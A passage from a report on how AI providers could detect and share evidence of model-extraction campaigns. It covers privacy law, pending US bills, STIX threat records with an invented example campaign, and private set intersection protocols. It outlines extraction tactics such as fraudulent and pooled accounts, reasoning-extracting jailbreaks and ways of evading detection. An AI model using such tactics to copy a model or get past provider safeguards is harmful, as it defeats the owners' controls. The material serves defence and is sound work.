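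How far this law applies to AI chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for services that carry or store messages between people, or process data for a customer. An AI company is itself the recipient of the prompt and writes the answer, and some companies may also train on the conversation. Courts might decide that these differences put some services outside the law, but a careful lawyer would not assume so.

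The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes no such exception for records. It covers any information that a provider can link to a person, which includes most email addresses and many IP addresses. A provider can share these without consent if the sharing passes three tests:

1. The provider or the recipient has a legitimate interest. The regulation's introductory text mentions fraud prevention and network security as examples.
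2. The sharing is necessary for that interest.
3. The customer's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

The necessity test is probably the most restrictive. If a rival could find the accounts from a description of the prompt template, the provider does not need to send email addresses. The recipient must also normally tell people within a month that it has obtained their data, unless telling them would seriously undermine the purpose of using it. Warning a campaign's operator might well undermine that purpose, but the exception is harder to justify once the recipient has cleared an account.

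The GDPR restricts automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German agency, can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily when deciding about a contract. By the same reasoning, a provider whose software flags an account could also be responsible if a rival closes the matching account without much checking of its own.

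The table shows how these laws would apply to four things a provider might send a rival, assuming the 2015 Act does not help. Its entries are inferred from the rules because no court has ruled on this kind of sharing.

| What the provider sends | Competition law | Stored Communications Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of an extraction technique | Little risk | Little risk if it does not describe a particular customer's prompts | Does not apply if there is no personal data |
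| IP addresses of a reseller's servers | Little risk | Allowed | Applies if someone can link an address to a person |
| Email addresses and payment details | Some risk if the list reveals much about the sender's customers | Allowed | Must pass all three tests |
| Prompts and answers | Some risk if they reveal business plans | Forbidden without consent or another exception | Same tests, but harder to pass because conversations reveal more |

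A provider's own promises can be stricter than any of these laws. Amazon, for example, has committed not to show customers' prompts to model developers. The FTC can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, so a company that wants to share customer details should first say so in its privacy policy.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill on extraction would create another channel, this one for reporting to the government. Section 4(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to set up a voluntary, confidential way for model owners to report attacks and fraudulent account networks. Only US owners of closed models could use it, so a cloud company or aggregator could not use it to report evidence about someone else's model.

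The section does not protect sharing between companies or create an exception to the Stored Communications Act. A developer that reported a suspect's email address to Commerce would have to rely on an existing exception, such as the one for protecting its own property. The bill would also have the government publish a list of attackers and advice on detecting extraction. The government could not publish an owner's confidential information without permission.

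The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, and CBO estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that it would require $35 million in spending through 2031. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered the text as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk, while the Senate was still stalled on its own. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

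Two other bills are at an earlier stage. The BLADE Act, a Senate bill from August, would have the government publish a list of foreign extractors and then impose export controls and sanctions on them (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026). The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October, would have NIST, the federal standards institute, define distillation attacks and then write voluntary standards for preventing them (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Companies could use an official definition when deciding what to share, but it would not protect them from lawsuits.

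### Should sharing have a legal safe harbour?

Just Security proposes that the DOJ and FTC issue a new statement, which they could do quickly, and that Congress then enact a safe harbour, which would survive a change of administration. The safe harbour would protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions. Congress could add it to the Model Theft Act or to a renewed 2015 Act.

Some evidence suggests that companies stop sharing information when they lose legal protection. In March 2025, DHS closed a council called CIPAC, which had let companies discuss threats with the government in confidence. According to FDD, oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government a working group's findings, and cancelled a meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*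 reports that the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks CIPAC's liability protections.

The 2015 Act's troubles seem to have done less damage. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Established networks can probably keep sharing for a while under uncertain law because their members already have contracts and habits. AI developers are new to sharing, so legal uncertainty is likely to hinder them more.

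A broad safe harbour could protect collusion. The developers sharing information would be each other's main competitors, and their terms often forbid customers from building rival models. If the law protected "coordination" in general, developers could agree on which customers to refuse and present this as a security measure. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting only the exchange of information and leaving each company to decide on its own whom to ban.

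Surveillance is a separate concern. Senator Ron Wyden called the 2015 Act "a surveillance bill by another name" during the debate over it. The government may use information it receives under the Act to investigate some other crimes, including fraud, identity theft and theft of trade secrets. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal much more about a person's private life than malware signatures do. A safe harbour that excluded prompts would meet much of this objection, but it would also exclude the one trace that resellers can't replace.

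Smaller and foreign developers have reason to worry about who defines extraction. Under the Model Theft Act, unauthorised use of a model to train another counts as an attack if it involves false credentials, evades access controls or breaks terms that forbid such training. The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign company that carries out such an attack, wherever it is based. A French start-up that used its own name and paid its bills could therefore end up on the public list for breaking a US rival's terms.

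*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill's aim but calls for changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list. Critics also fear that the list would rely too heavily on what AI companies disclose, without independent checks.

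The narrower definition would also suit information sharing, because fraud gives a provider a firmer basis for calling the activity a cybersecurity threat and is easier for a second provider to check than a customer's intentions. However, it would give providers no new protection for sharing information about a company that extracts a model under its own name. They need that information least, because the developer already knows whom to ban or sue.

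## How can a campaign be described so that another provider can recognise it?

An analyst who finds a campaign can email a description to a colleague at another provider, who can then search for the same behaviour. This works for a few reports a month between people who know each other, but software can't act on an email, and analysts may use different words for the same behaviour or forget to say how sure they are. Threat-sharing groups therefore often use Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard format for describing attacks. STIX was designed to describe hacking, and AI traffic only partly fits it.

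### The parts of a STIX record

The standards body OASIS approved the current version, STIX 2.1, in June 2021 and announced it together with TAXII, a protocol for sending the records (OASIS, 2021). STIX 2.1 builds on work that the US Department of Homeland Security contributed. Governments still publish in the format. For example, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK, 2026) came with its indicators as STIX files.

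A STIX record is a set of linked objects. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines more than thirty kinds, and seven of them matter most for an extraction campaign:

- Observed data are plain facts, such as 12,000 connections from one address on 3 December.
- An indicator is a pattern that a recipient can search for.
- Infrastructure means the servers or services that an operator uses.
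- A campaign is a set of hostile activities over a period, usually with one aim.
- A threat actor is the person or organisation responsible.
- A relationship is a labelled link between two objects, for instance from an indicator to the campaign it indicates.
- A sighting is a report that somebody has seen an indicator or another object, with a count.

Most objects can have a confidence value from 0 to 100, which records how sure the sender is. The value isn't a tested probability, so one company's 80 may be as reliable as another's 50. A group could check how reliable each member's values are by comparing them with what recipients later found.

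Every indicator has a start date, but the expiry date is optional. An indicator without one stays valid indefinitely. A group of AI providers should require an expiry date, because resellers replace accounts within hours and an abandoned address may soon belong to somebody else. A sender can also mark an object as revoked if it turns out to be wrong.

### An invented campaign

Suppose Provider A finds several hundred accounts collecting worked solutions to maths problems. It calls the campaign Grey Heron and writes two indicators, one for the servers and one for the accounts' behaviour. Without its sharing label, the first looks like this:

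```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f0c7a52-6d1e-4b8a-9c47-52e1d0a9b6f3",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Grey Heron relay servers",
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value ISSUBSET '203.0.113.0/24']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "confidence": 60,
  "valid_from": "2026-11-09T00:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-08T00:00:00Z"
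}
```

The pattern matches any of 256 neighbouring IP addresses. The table lists each part of the record and what Provider B, the recipient, could do with it.

| Part of the record | Content | What Provider B does |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Grey Heron, first seen 9 November, collects maths solutions for training | Searches its logs back to that date and files later reports under the same name |
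| Infrastructure | Rented relay servers | Allows for unrelated people using the same servers |
| Indicator 1: IP range | 203.0.113.0/24 | Lists the accounts that connected from it, but bans none for that alone |
| Indicator 1: confidence and expiry | 60; 8 December 2026 | Treats matches as leads, and stops matching on that date |
| Indicator 2: payment pattern | At least 20 accounts opened within two days, using prepaid cards from one issuer | Searches its own billing records |
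| Indicator 2: usage rhythm | Never more than 8 of any 40 accounts busy at once, day or night | Tests the timing of accounts that fit the payment pattern |
| Indicator 2: confidence and expiry | 80; 1 March 2027 | Repeats the search for three months |
| Relationships | Both indicators point to Grey Heron, which uses the relay servers | Reviews accounts that match both indicators first |
| Sharing label | Recipient's own organisation only | Does not forward the record |

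The record doesn't include a threat actor because Provider A doesn't know who is responsible, and Provider B can investigate without a name. It also contains no customer email addresses, card numbers or prompts.

Suppose Provider B finds 300 accounts that used the address range, 60 of which also fit the payment pattern and the rhythm. It reviews those 60, finds that they break its own terms and closes them. It leaves the other 240 alone because they may belong to people who rent servers from the same company. It then returns a sighting with a count of 60 and no account details. If it had found nothing, it could have sent a count of zero. If it disagreed with the description because the address range belonged to a university, it could say so in a STIX "opinion" object.

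### Sending the record and limiting who sees it

Providers can send STIX records by any method, but OASIS designed a companion protocol, TAXII, for sharing them. *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) describes servers that hold collections of records, which members request over an encrypted web connection. A server can keep separate collections for separate trust groups, so the three developers affected by one campaign could share a collection that other members can't open.

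The current version has no push service. Its designers reserved the name "channels" for one but left the details to a later version, so each recipient has to keep asking for new records. A provider that checks once a day could receive a warning almost 24 hours late, which is too slow against resellers. Checking every few minutes mostly solves this, and analysts can still phone each other about urgent cases.

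The sharing label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colours banks use to control who sees a warning. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the current rules in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. An amber label allows recipients to inform clients who buy security services from them, and a large cloud company may have thousands of these clients. A stricter label, AMBER+STRICT, limits the information to the recipient's organisation. But FIRST defines an organisation broadly enough to include all the members of a sharing body, so a sender that means only one company should say so.

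TLP labels don't cover what recipients may do with the information. If a sender wants Provider B to delete a record after 30 days, or to ban an account only after a human review, it has to add those conditions separately. FIRST also leaves the designers of automated exchanges to decide how the labels should work there.

Many organisations store and exchange such records with MISP, a free open-source platform. Each organisation can run its own copy, choose which entries to share with which partners, and convert them to and from STIX. MISP compares new entries with old ones and warns users when an entry contains an address known to be harmless, such as that of a popular website. Users can also report an entry as a false alarm.

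MISP can lower an indicator's score as it ages, which is gentler than a single expiry date. Its standard formula is:

score = starting score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since anyone last saw the indicator, τ is its expected lifetime, and δ controls how early the score falls. With a starting score of 80, a lifetime of ten days and δ set to 1, the score after five days is 40. With δ set to 2, most of the loss comes early, and the score after five days is about 23. A new sighting resets t to zero. The score's reliability depends on the chosen lifetime, and AI providers would have to learn suitable values from their own cases.

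### Which indicators are worth sharing?

A good indicator is hard for the operator to change, matches few innocent people and reveals little about anyone's private life. No type does well on all three. The table ranks five types from easiest to hardest to change, based on how each one works.

| Indicator | How quickly an operator can change it | Innocent people who match | What it reveals about users |
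|---|---|---|---|
| Client software signature | Minutes, often by editing one line | Very many | Very little |
| IP address | Minutes to hours | From one household to thousands of people | Approximate location, sometimes an employer |
| Prompt-template fingerprint | Minutes for the wording, longer for the task | Few if the template is unusual | The subject of conversations, and possibly their text |
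| Card fingerprint | Hours to days, or faster with virtual cards | Very few | A link between one person's accounts at several companies |
| Description of group behaviour | Days to months, often at a cost in speed | Some businesses that run automated jobs | Little, if it describes no individual |

The client software signature is the weakest. Programs normally send their name with each request, but the name is easy to fake. Security Arsenal's *AA26-251a* (2026), a security company's guide to the September advisory, includes a rule that flags requests from common programming tools such as python-requests. The guide lists legitimate business software as a source of false alarms, yet its sample defence script blocks several of those tools. A provider that used the script would lock out many paying developers, while an operator could get back in by changing the name. The way a program sets up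 its encrypted connection is a better signature because it is harder to change, but it is the same for everyone using the same version of the program.

An IP address shared with another provider is useful for only a short time, and other people may be using it. The same guide has a search for addresses whose accounts average more than 100 requests each in a day, with at least six hours between the first request and the last. That search could flag an office of 30 programmers on any working day, but it would miss a reseller network that sends six requests a day from each account.

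The network that hosts an address may be useful for longer than the address itself. Johnson (2026), in *Disposable Domains, Durable Hosting*, describes four hacking operations, watched for five months, that all ran from one hosting company's network. The attackers varied their later steps, but the web page that first tricked the victim always came from that network. The company specialised in "bulletproof" hosting, which means ignoring complaints about customers. However, AI resellers can rent servers from ordinary companies, where blocking the whole network would affect many innocent businesses.

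Card fingerprints are more precise. A payment processor computes a code from the card number, so a provider can recognise the same card on several accounts without storing the number. Two providers may get different codes for the same card, so they would need to agree on a common method. The code could also be used to track one person across companies, so it is better suited to secret matching than to a shared list. The payment pattern in the Grey Heron record avoids this problem because it describes the group of accounts and does not identify any card.

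Behaviour takes the most effort to change. According to CyberInsider, US agencies recommend watching for signals such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, activity around the clock and business-scale traffic from consumer subscriptions. An operator can avoid all of these by working more slowly or paying more, and large business customers produce some of the same signals, according to eSecurity Planet. A useful description therefore combines several signals, as the Grey Heron record does, and gives numbers that another provider can test.

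### Fingerprinting a prompt

Prompts are the one trace that resellers can't replace, so providers may want to share them in disguised form. The simplest disguise is an ordinary hash, but it matches only identical text, and an extraction campaign puts a new question into its template each time.

A provider can improve on this by leaving out the part that changes and hashing only the fixed wording. This catches a reused template until the operator rephrases it, which a language model can do thousands of times at little cost. The method also flags innocent users. Some open-source coding tools add the same long instructions to every request and have each user supply their own API key, so the same template appears in many unrelated accounts.

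Other fingerprints are designed to be similar when the texts are similar. One common method splits each text into overlapping runs of three words and compares the sets. "Solve the problem and show every step" and "Solve this problem and show every step" each have five such runs. They share three of the seven distinct runs, so their similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. MinHash estimates this similarity from short codes. It applies, say, 100 hash functions to each set and keeps the smallest result from each function. For these two sentences, about 43 of the 100 results will match.

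Matching three-word runs still misses a full paraphrase. "Work out the answer and explain your reasoning" shares no three-word run with either sentence. An embedding, the vector an encoder produces, would probably place it close to both. Providers could compare embeddings only if they all used the same encoder.

The better a fingerprint matches text despite small changes, the more it reveals about that text. Suppose a recipient tries to guess a sentence that a customer wrote. With an ordinary hash, a guess that is wrong by one word looks no better than a random one, but MinHash gives a nearly correct guess a high score, so the recipient can improve it word by word. Embeddings contain even more information, and software can sometimes reconstruct much of the original text from them.

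A provider can reduce this risk by fingerprinting only wording that appears in many accounts, since such wording is unlikely to contain one person's secrets, or by sharing an average over thousands of prompts. It can also describe the template in plain words and let each recipient write its own search. A description such as "asks for a full solution, then asks the model to grade it from 1 to 10" also covers paraphrases and contains no user's text.

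### What STIX lacks for AI traffic

STIX 2.1 has standard objects for 18 kinds of technical evidence, including IP addresses, email addresses, user accounts and files. It has none for a prompt, a model, an API key, a token count or a payment card. Its pattern language can describe 500 connections from one address within an hour, but it can only compare values with constants, so it can't describe forty accounts that take turns.

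A group of providers can fill these gaps in two ways. The first is to publish an extension, which formally defines new objects or fields. The group could define an "AI exchange" object with fields for the model, the number of tokens and the type of task, but none for the prompt. Software that doesn't recognise the extension can still use the standard parts of the record.

The second option is to write patterns in another language. An indicator specifies the language of its pattern, and OASIS permits languages beyond its suggested list. The second Grey Heron indicator would need another language because its payment pattern and rhythm both depend on comparing accounts. Every member would then need software that reads the new language and gets the same result from the same records, which takes more work than agreeing on field names.

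At least one language for describing prompts already exists. NOVA, an open-source tool that security researcher Thomas Roccia released in 2025, uses rules modelled on those for recognising malware. A rule can combine keywords, similarity in meaning to an example, and a question about the prompt for a language model to answer. Such a rule could describe an extraction template well, but NOVA examines prompts one at a time and would miss a pattern that appears only across accounts. The OECD's 2025 framework for reporting AI incidents is less suitable because it is meant to record what harm an AI system did and to whom.

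A better format won't improve the information companies put into it. STIX has long supported descriptions of campaigns, behaviour and confidence, yet Jin and colleagues found mostly malware signatures and web addresses in public STIX data. AI providers could start with a page of agreed fields and a few real cases, then write a formal STIX extension once they know which fields help.

### A common vocabulary for techniques

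Providers also need common names for what operators do. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems and defences against them (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, and gives each technique a code. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) introduced a MITRE project on sharing AI security incidents.

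The closest match for extraction is AML.T0024, which covers taking information out of a model through its normal interface. CIRCL, the Luxembourg security centre that leads MISP's development, has included the code in MISP's library, so users can attach it to a record. Because AML.T0024 also covers attempts to recover private training data, a provider should use the narrower code for copying a model. Otherwise, the recipient may look for attempts to recover training data instead.

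In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI matched much of the reported activity to ATLAS, including the use of resellers, access through fraudulent accounts and jailbreaks that extract reasoning. The ATLAS codes help analysts sort reports and count how often a technique appears. But "access through fraudulent accounts" fits thousands of unrelated cases, so the codes don't help much with finding accounts, and a report needs the indicators as well.

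According to SecureWorld, ATLAS did not yet cover four of the behaviours in the advisory: evading regional and subscription limits with pooled premium accounts, routing requests through one central system, automatically stripping metadata, and choosing routes by cost. StepFun, for example, gained access through pools of employee accounts and spread sessions evenly between them.

A single provider has a fair chance of detecting the pooled subscriptions, because consumer accounts with business-scale traffic stand out in its own records. The other three happen mostly on the operator's side. A provider might notice missing metadata or a rise in traffic after a price cut, but many honest companies also use routing software, remove unnecessary data and look for the cheapest model. If MITRE gives these behaviours codes, providers will be able to report them consistently, but they will still have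 to compare records to discover that the same router is sending requests to several of them.

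## Can providers find the accounts they have in common without revealing the rest?

Providers can find the accounts they have in common without revealing the rest, but only if the operator used the same details with each provider. Private set intersection (PSI) is a cryptographic protocol that shows two companies which entries their lists share and little else. Companies have used PSI or similar protocols for advertising and password checks, and researchers have run PSI on lists of more than 16 million entries. However, PSI can't distinguish a company's real customers from names the company has guessed.

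### Why hashing the lists doesn't protect them

Suppose Provider A has 10,000 suspicious IP addresses and wants to know which of them Provider B has also flagged. The obvious approach is for both companies to hash their addresses with the same function and compare the results. The same address always gives the same hash, and nobody can calculate the address from the hash.

B can identify entries on A's list by hashing guesses and looking for matches. IPv4, the older address format that is still common, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can hash them all in about four seconds, and B can then look up every IPv4 address on A's list. B can do the same with 16-digit card numbers, because only about a billion are possible once it knows the six digits that identify the issuer. Nobody can list every possible email address, but B can hash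 the addresses of its own customers and any that have leaked in data breaches.

Two common fixes don't solve this. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from guessing, but A and B must both have the key to get comparable results, so each can still guess the other's data. A deliberately slow hash only delays the guessing. If each hash took a tenth of a second, a thousand processors would still hash every IPv4 address in five days.

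According to the FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), anyone can reverse the hashes of common identifiers by guessing. In a case the post cites, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing and learn who was looking for counselling. An AI provider that promised to share only anonymous data and then sent hashes could face a similar complaint.

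### How private matching works

The simplest PSI protocol adapts the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to. Each provider chooses a secret number and masks both lists by raising every entry to that power. If an entry is h and the secret numbers are a and b, the order of masking doesn't matter, because (hᵃ)ᵇ and (hᵇ)ᵃ both equal hᵃᵇ. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

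1. A and B turn each identifier into a number h, using the same public hash function.
2. A raises its numbers to its secret exponent a and sends the results to B. B raises its own numbers to b and sends them to A.
3. B raises A's masked numbers to b and returns them in the same order. A raises B's masked numbers to a.
4. A compares the two doubly masked lists. Equal numbers mean equal identifiers.

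Here is a run with the prime 23, two identifiers on each list, and secret exponents of 3 for A and 5 for B:

| Stage | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| After the owner's mask | 2³ → 8, 3³ → 4 | 3⁵ → 13, 4⁵ → 12 |
| After the other company's mask | 8⁵ → 16, 4⁵ → 12 | 13³ → 12, 12³ → 3 |

The final lists, {16, 12} and {12, 3}, have only 12 in common. It is the second entry on A's list, so A knows that B also has the identifier with hash 3. (The 12 in the middle row is a coincidence, which happens easily with such small numbers.)

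B receives only 8 and 4 from A, never A's hashes. To test a guess, B would have to mask it with A's exponent, which B doesn't know. In this example B could find the exponent by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers so large that no existing computer could do so.

The protocol requires modest bandwidth and computation. Modern systems usually replace the prime with an elliptic curve, on which a masked entry takes about 32 bytes. With a million entries on each side, the three transfers total about 96 megabytes. One processor core can mask very roughly 20,000 entries a second, so the four million maskings would take it a little over three minutes. Newer protocols replace most of this arithmetic with faster operations.

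Providers would need to repeat the comparison often to keep up with resellers' new accounts. *Updatable Private Set Intersection from Symmetric-Key Techniques* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls ordinary PSI "extremely practical" but says that this was not yet true of versions designed for changing lists. At these sizes, two providers could just rerun the whole comparison every hour.

### Learning less than the matches, or more

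If B shuffles A's doubly masked list before returning it in step 3, A can count the matches but can't tell which of its entries matched. Two providers could use this count as a first test. If their lists of 5,000 flagged accounts have three entries in common, they probably have little to investigate together, but 900 would give them good reason to ask their lawyers about going further.

Even a count of matches can be sensitive, since it shows how much two competitors' customers overlap. Alborch, De Kerdrel and colleagues, in *Outsourced Private Set Intersection for Pairwise Analytics*, describe a protocol that adds up the matches across many pairs of lists and reveals only the total. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who form 15 pairs, could use it to find out whether any of their lists overlap without learning which members share the most suspected accounts.

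Providers may also want to know how suspicious the other company finds the shared accounts. Google's *Private Join and Compute* can help by adding up numbers attached to the matches. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a company add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The parties learn how many identifiers they share and the sum of the attached values, as Ion, Kreuter and colleagues (2020) explain in *Private Intersection-Sum Protocols with Applications to Attributing Aggregate Ad Conversions*.

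Suppose A enters 300 flagged accounts and B attaches a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of its own accounts. If 60 accounts match and their scores total 4,800, the average is 80, and B evidently considers these accounts risky too. If the total is 300, the average is only 5, and A may have flagged them by mistake. But an average can hide a few very suspicious accounts among many ordinary ones. Lehmann, Mouchet and Sidorenko (2026) propose a protocol that gives one company the matched records, along with data that several other companies attach to them. That would be more useful to an investigator, but it discloses much more about each customer.

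Ordinary PSI treats two identifiers that differ by one character as unrelated. Providers can avoid some of these missed matches by standardising email addresses first, for example by removing the tags that some services let users add. Approximate or "fuzzy" PSI also matches entries that are close but not identical. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) reports tests on lists of up to 65,536 entries, each a set of 4 to 16 numbers. In one test with the largest lists, two entries matched if each of their eight numbers differed by at most 32. In that test, the new protocol ran 50 times as fast as one earlier protocol and 145 times as fast as another.

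Two providers could describe each account by eight numbers, such as its share of requests at night and its average prompt length, and match accounts that behave alike. This would also match honest customers with similar behaviour. The encoders that summarise prompts produce a few hundred numbers per prompt, far more than the sixteen in the largest test.

A less demanding option for prompt templates is to combine count-only PSI with MinHash codes. Each provider would enter its template's codes, labelled by position, and the share that matched would show how similar the wording was. Neither provider would receive the other's codes, so neither could refine a guess at the other's template word by word on its own computers.

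### Revealing only what several providers have flagged

A match between two lists may be a coincidence, especially if the identifier is an IP address that many people use. An over-threshold protocol reveals an identifier only if at least t of n providers have entered it. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents the most relevant one, designed for universities and research institutes under attack from the same addresses.

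Their protocol relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. With a threshold of three, each participant uses a shared secret key to turn an address into a parabola that passes through zero at x = 0. Participant 1 calculates the height of the curve at x = 1, participant 2 at x = 2, and so on. They send these heights to an aggregator, which doesn't have the key.

Suppose an address gives the curve y = x² + 2x. Participants 1, 2 and 3 send its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 8 and 15. The aggregator draws a parabola through the three points and, because it passes through the origin, concludes that all three entered the same address. If participant 3 had entered a different address and sent 20, the parabola would have crossed x = 0 at 5, so there would be no match. The aggregator learns nothing from two heights alone, because some parabola through the origin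 fits any two of them.

The aggregator also has to know which heights to test together, so each participant uses the key to assign its heights to slots in a table and fills the empty slots with random numbers. Two addresses sometimes map to the same slot, so each participant prepares 20 tables with different arrangements, which reduces the chance of missing a shared address to less than one in a trillion. At the end, the aggregator knows which participants share an address but not what it is, and each participant learns which of its own addresses reached the threshold.

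Arpaci and colleagues tested this on a week of real records from 54 institutions in a Canadian programme run by CANARIE, a research network. CANARIE already looks for outside addresses that contact several institutions within a short time, a rule that caught 95% of multi-institution attacks in an earlier study. The institutions still send CANARIE readable records because the private protocol was only an experiment.

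*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that doesn't need an aggregator. One participant, the leader, learns which of its own entries reached the threshold and which other participants have them. AI providers would need those names to know whom to contact. The protocol misses any entry that isn't on the leader's list, even if every other participant has it, so the providers would have to take turns as leader. With six providers and a threshold of three, four turns are enough, because any three providers include at least one of the four leaders.

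| Protocol | Participants | Threshold | Largest list | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaci and colleagues, average over the week | 33 | 3 | 144,045 | 170 seconds |
| Arpaci and colleagues, slowest hour | 40 | 3 | 220,011 | 438 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues, fast version | 6 | 3 | 262,144 | 30 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues, fast version | 10 | 5 | 262,144 | 182 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues, stronger version | 6 | 3 | 65,536 | 299 seconds |
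| Yang and colleagues, stronger version | 10 | 5 | 65,536 | 903 seconds |

The Canadian times cover only the aggregator's work on a server with 80 processor cores. Yang and colleagues ran every participant on one large machine with no network delays, so separate companies would need longer. At a threshold of three, their fast version also assumes that no two participants secretly share what they see. The stronger version stays secure even if all but one of the participants secretly share what they see.

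The aggregator would have less work with a handful of AI providers than with 40 institutions, because it has to test every possible group of three participants. There are 9,880 such groups among 40 participants but only 20 among six. For lists of the same length, its running time would fall from 438 seconds to about one, although each provider would still need time to prepare its tables. In the slowest hour, each institution's tables would have taken up about 100 megabytes, or 4 gigabytes for all 40.

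AI providers could not use the Canadian rule for deciding what is suspicious, because many people use three AI services in a morning, whereas an outside address has little reason to open connections inside three universities within an hour. Providers would therefore have to enter only accounts they had already flagged. They would learn when other providers had flagged the same accounts, but they would miss any campaign that no provider had noticed. With a threshold of three, they would also miss every campaign that used only two providers.

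### What companies have learned from using it

Google's Password Checkup, launched in 2019, warned people when their username and password appeared in a collection of stolen logins. The user's browser had to query the collection without revealing the password to Google, and Google didn't want to hand over the collection. Google (2019) explained that methods that hide everything about a query would have required exchanging far too much data, because the collection held more than four billion records.

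Google instead accepted a small leak, in which the browser reveals a short piece of a hash and the server returns only the masked records that share it. A two-byte piece would narrow four billion records to about 61,000. A small AI developer could use a similar design to check each new account against a shared list of flagged identifiers without downloading the list.

*Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that checked 21 million logins and flagged 1.5% of them. Only 26% of the warnings led users to choose a new password, and users actively dismissed about as many. AI providers would also leave matches unaddressed if their analysts received more than they could investigate.

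Google has also used private sums for several years to measure advertising. An advertiser enters its customers' purchases, Google enters the people who clicked on an advertisement, and the advertiser learns how much those people spent in total. This use shows that companies that compete or distrust each other can run such protocols routinely. But in advertising both sides want an accurate total, and neither uses the result to accuse anyone.

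In 2021, Apple announced a system for comparing photos in users' iCloud accounts with known images of child sexual abuse, using a form of PSI with approximate matching and a threshold. Critics pointed out that users couldn't see which images were on Apple's list. According to *PICS* (Goel, Miao and colleagues, 2026), many worried that Apple could use different lists for different people or add harmless images to find out what someone had stored. Apple eventually dropped the plan.

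The cryptography did not resolve that objection because it protected the comparison but left Apple in charge of the list. An AI provider's customers could reasonably object for the same reason, since they would have to trust that a list of suspected extraction accounts didn't also contain journalists, or companies that a provider wanted to track.

### What a match gives away

Private set intersection (PSI) hides the entries that don't match, but both companies can learn the ones that do. If A and B compare flagged accounts, A learns from a match that the person is a customer of B and that B suspects them. That person may be an innocent programmer who bought access from a disreputable reseller. Even if the comparison is encrypted, the disclosure has to satisfy privacy law and each company's promises to its customers.

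A neutral operator, such as the Frontier Model Forum, could limit the damage by running the aggregator that Arpaci and colleagues describe. The aggregator can count the entries that the same providers share, so it could release results only when there are at least 20 matches, since a lone match is more likely to be a coincidence. But the operator wouldn't know whether 20 matches came from one campaign or from 20 unrelated people, and the threshold would suppress warnings about a campaign that had just begun.

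The arrangement also depends on the aggregator staying separate from the providers. If one provider gave it the shared key, the aggregator could calculate the heights for every IPv4 address and recover the lists by guessing, just as with ordinary hashes. Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Output* that such separation can fail under a subpoena or pressure from a regulator. A second version of the protocol splits the key between several holders and remains safe if at least one of them is honest, but participants take about ten times as long to prepare their entries.

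### Guessing a rival's customers

PSI can't check whether the entries are genuine. Suppose B enters the work email addresses of 50,000 software buyers, most of whom have never used its service. If A has entered its full customer list, B learns which of those buyers are A's customers. Security proofs don't rule this out. As Bartusek, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out, secure computation normally places no restriction on what a dishonest party can enter.

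The simplest protection is for A to enter only flagged accounts. B could then use guesses to identify people A suspects, but would learn nothing about the rest of A's customers. A campaign operator with a friend at one of the providers might still want to know which accounts are flagged, so as to abandon them.

Revealing only the number of matches doesn't stop B from finding a name by guessing if B can run the protocol repeatedly. If B enters 1,024 guesses and one matches, B can run the protocol again with half of them, and the count will show which half contains the match. Ten such runs narrow the list to the matching name.

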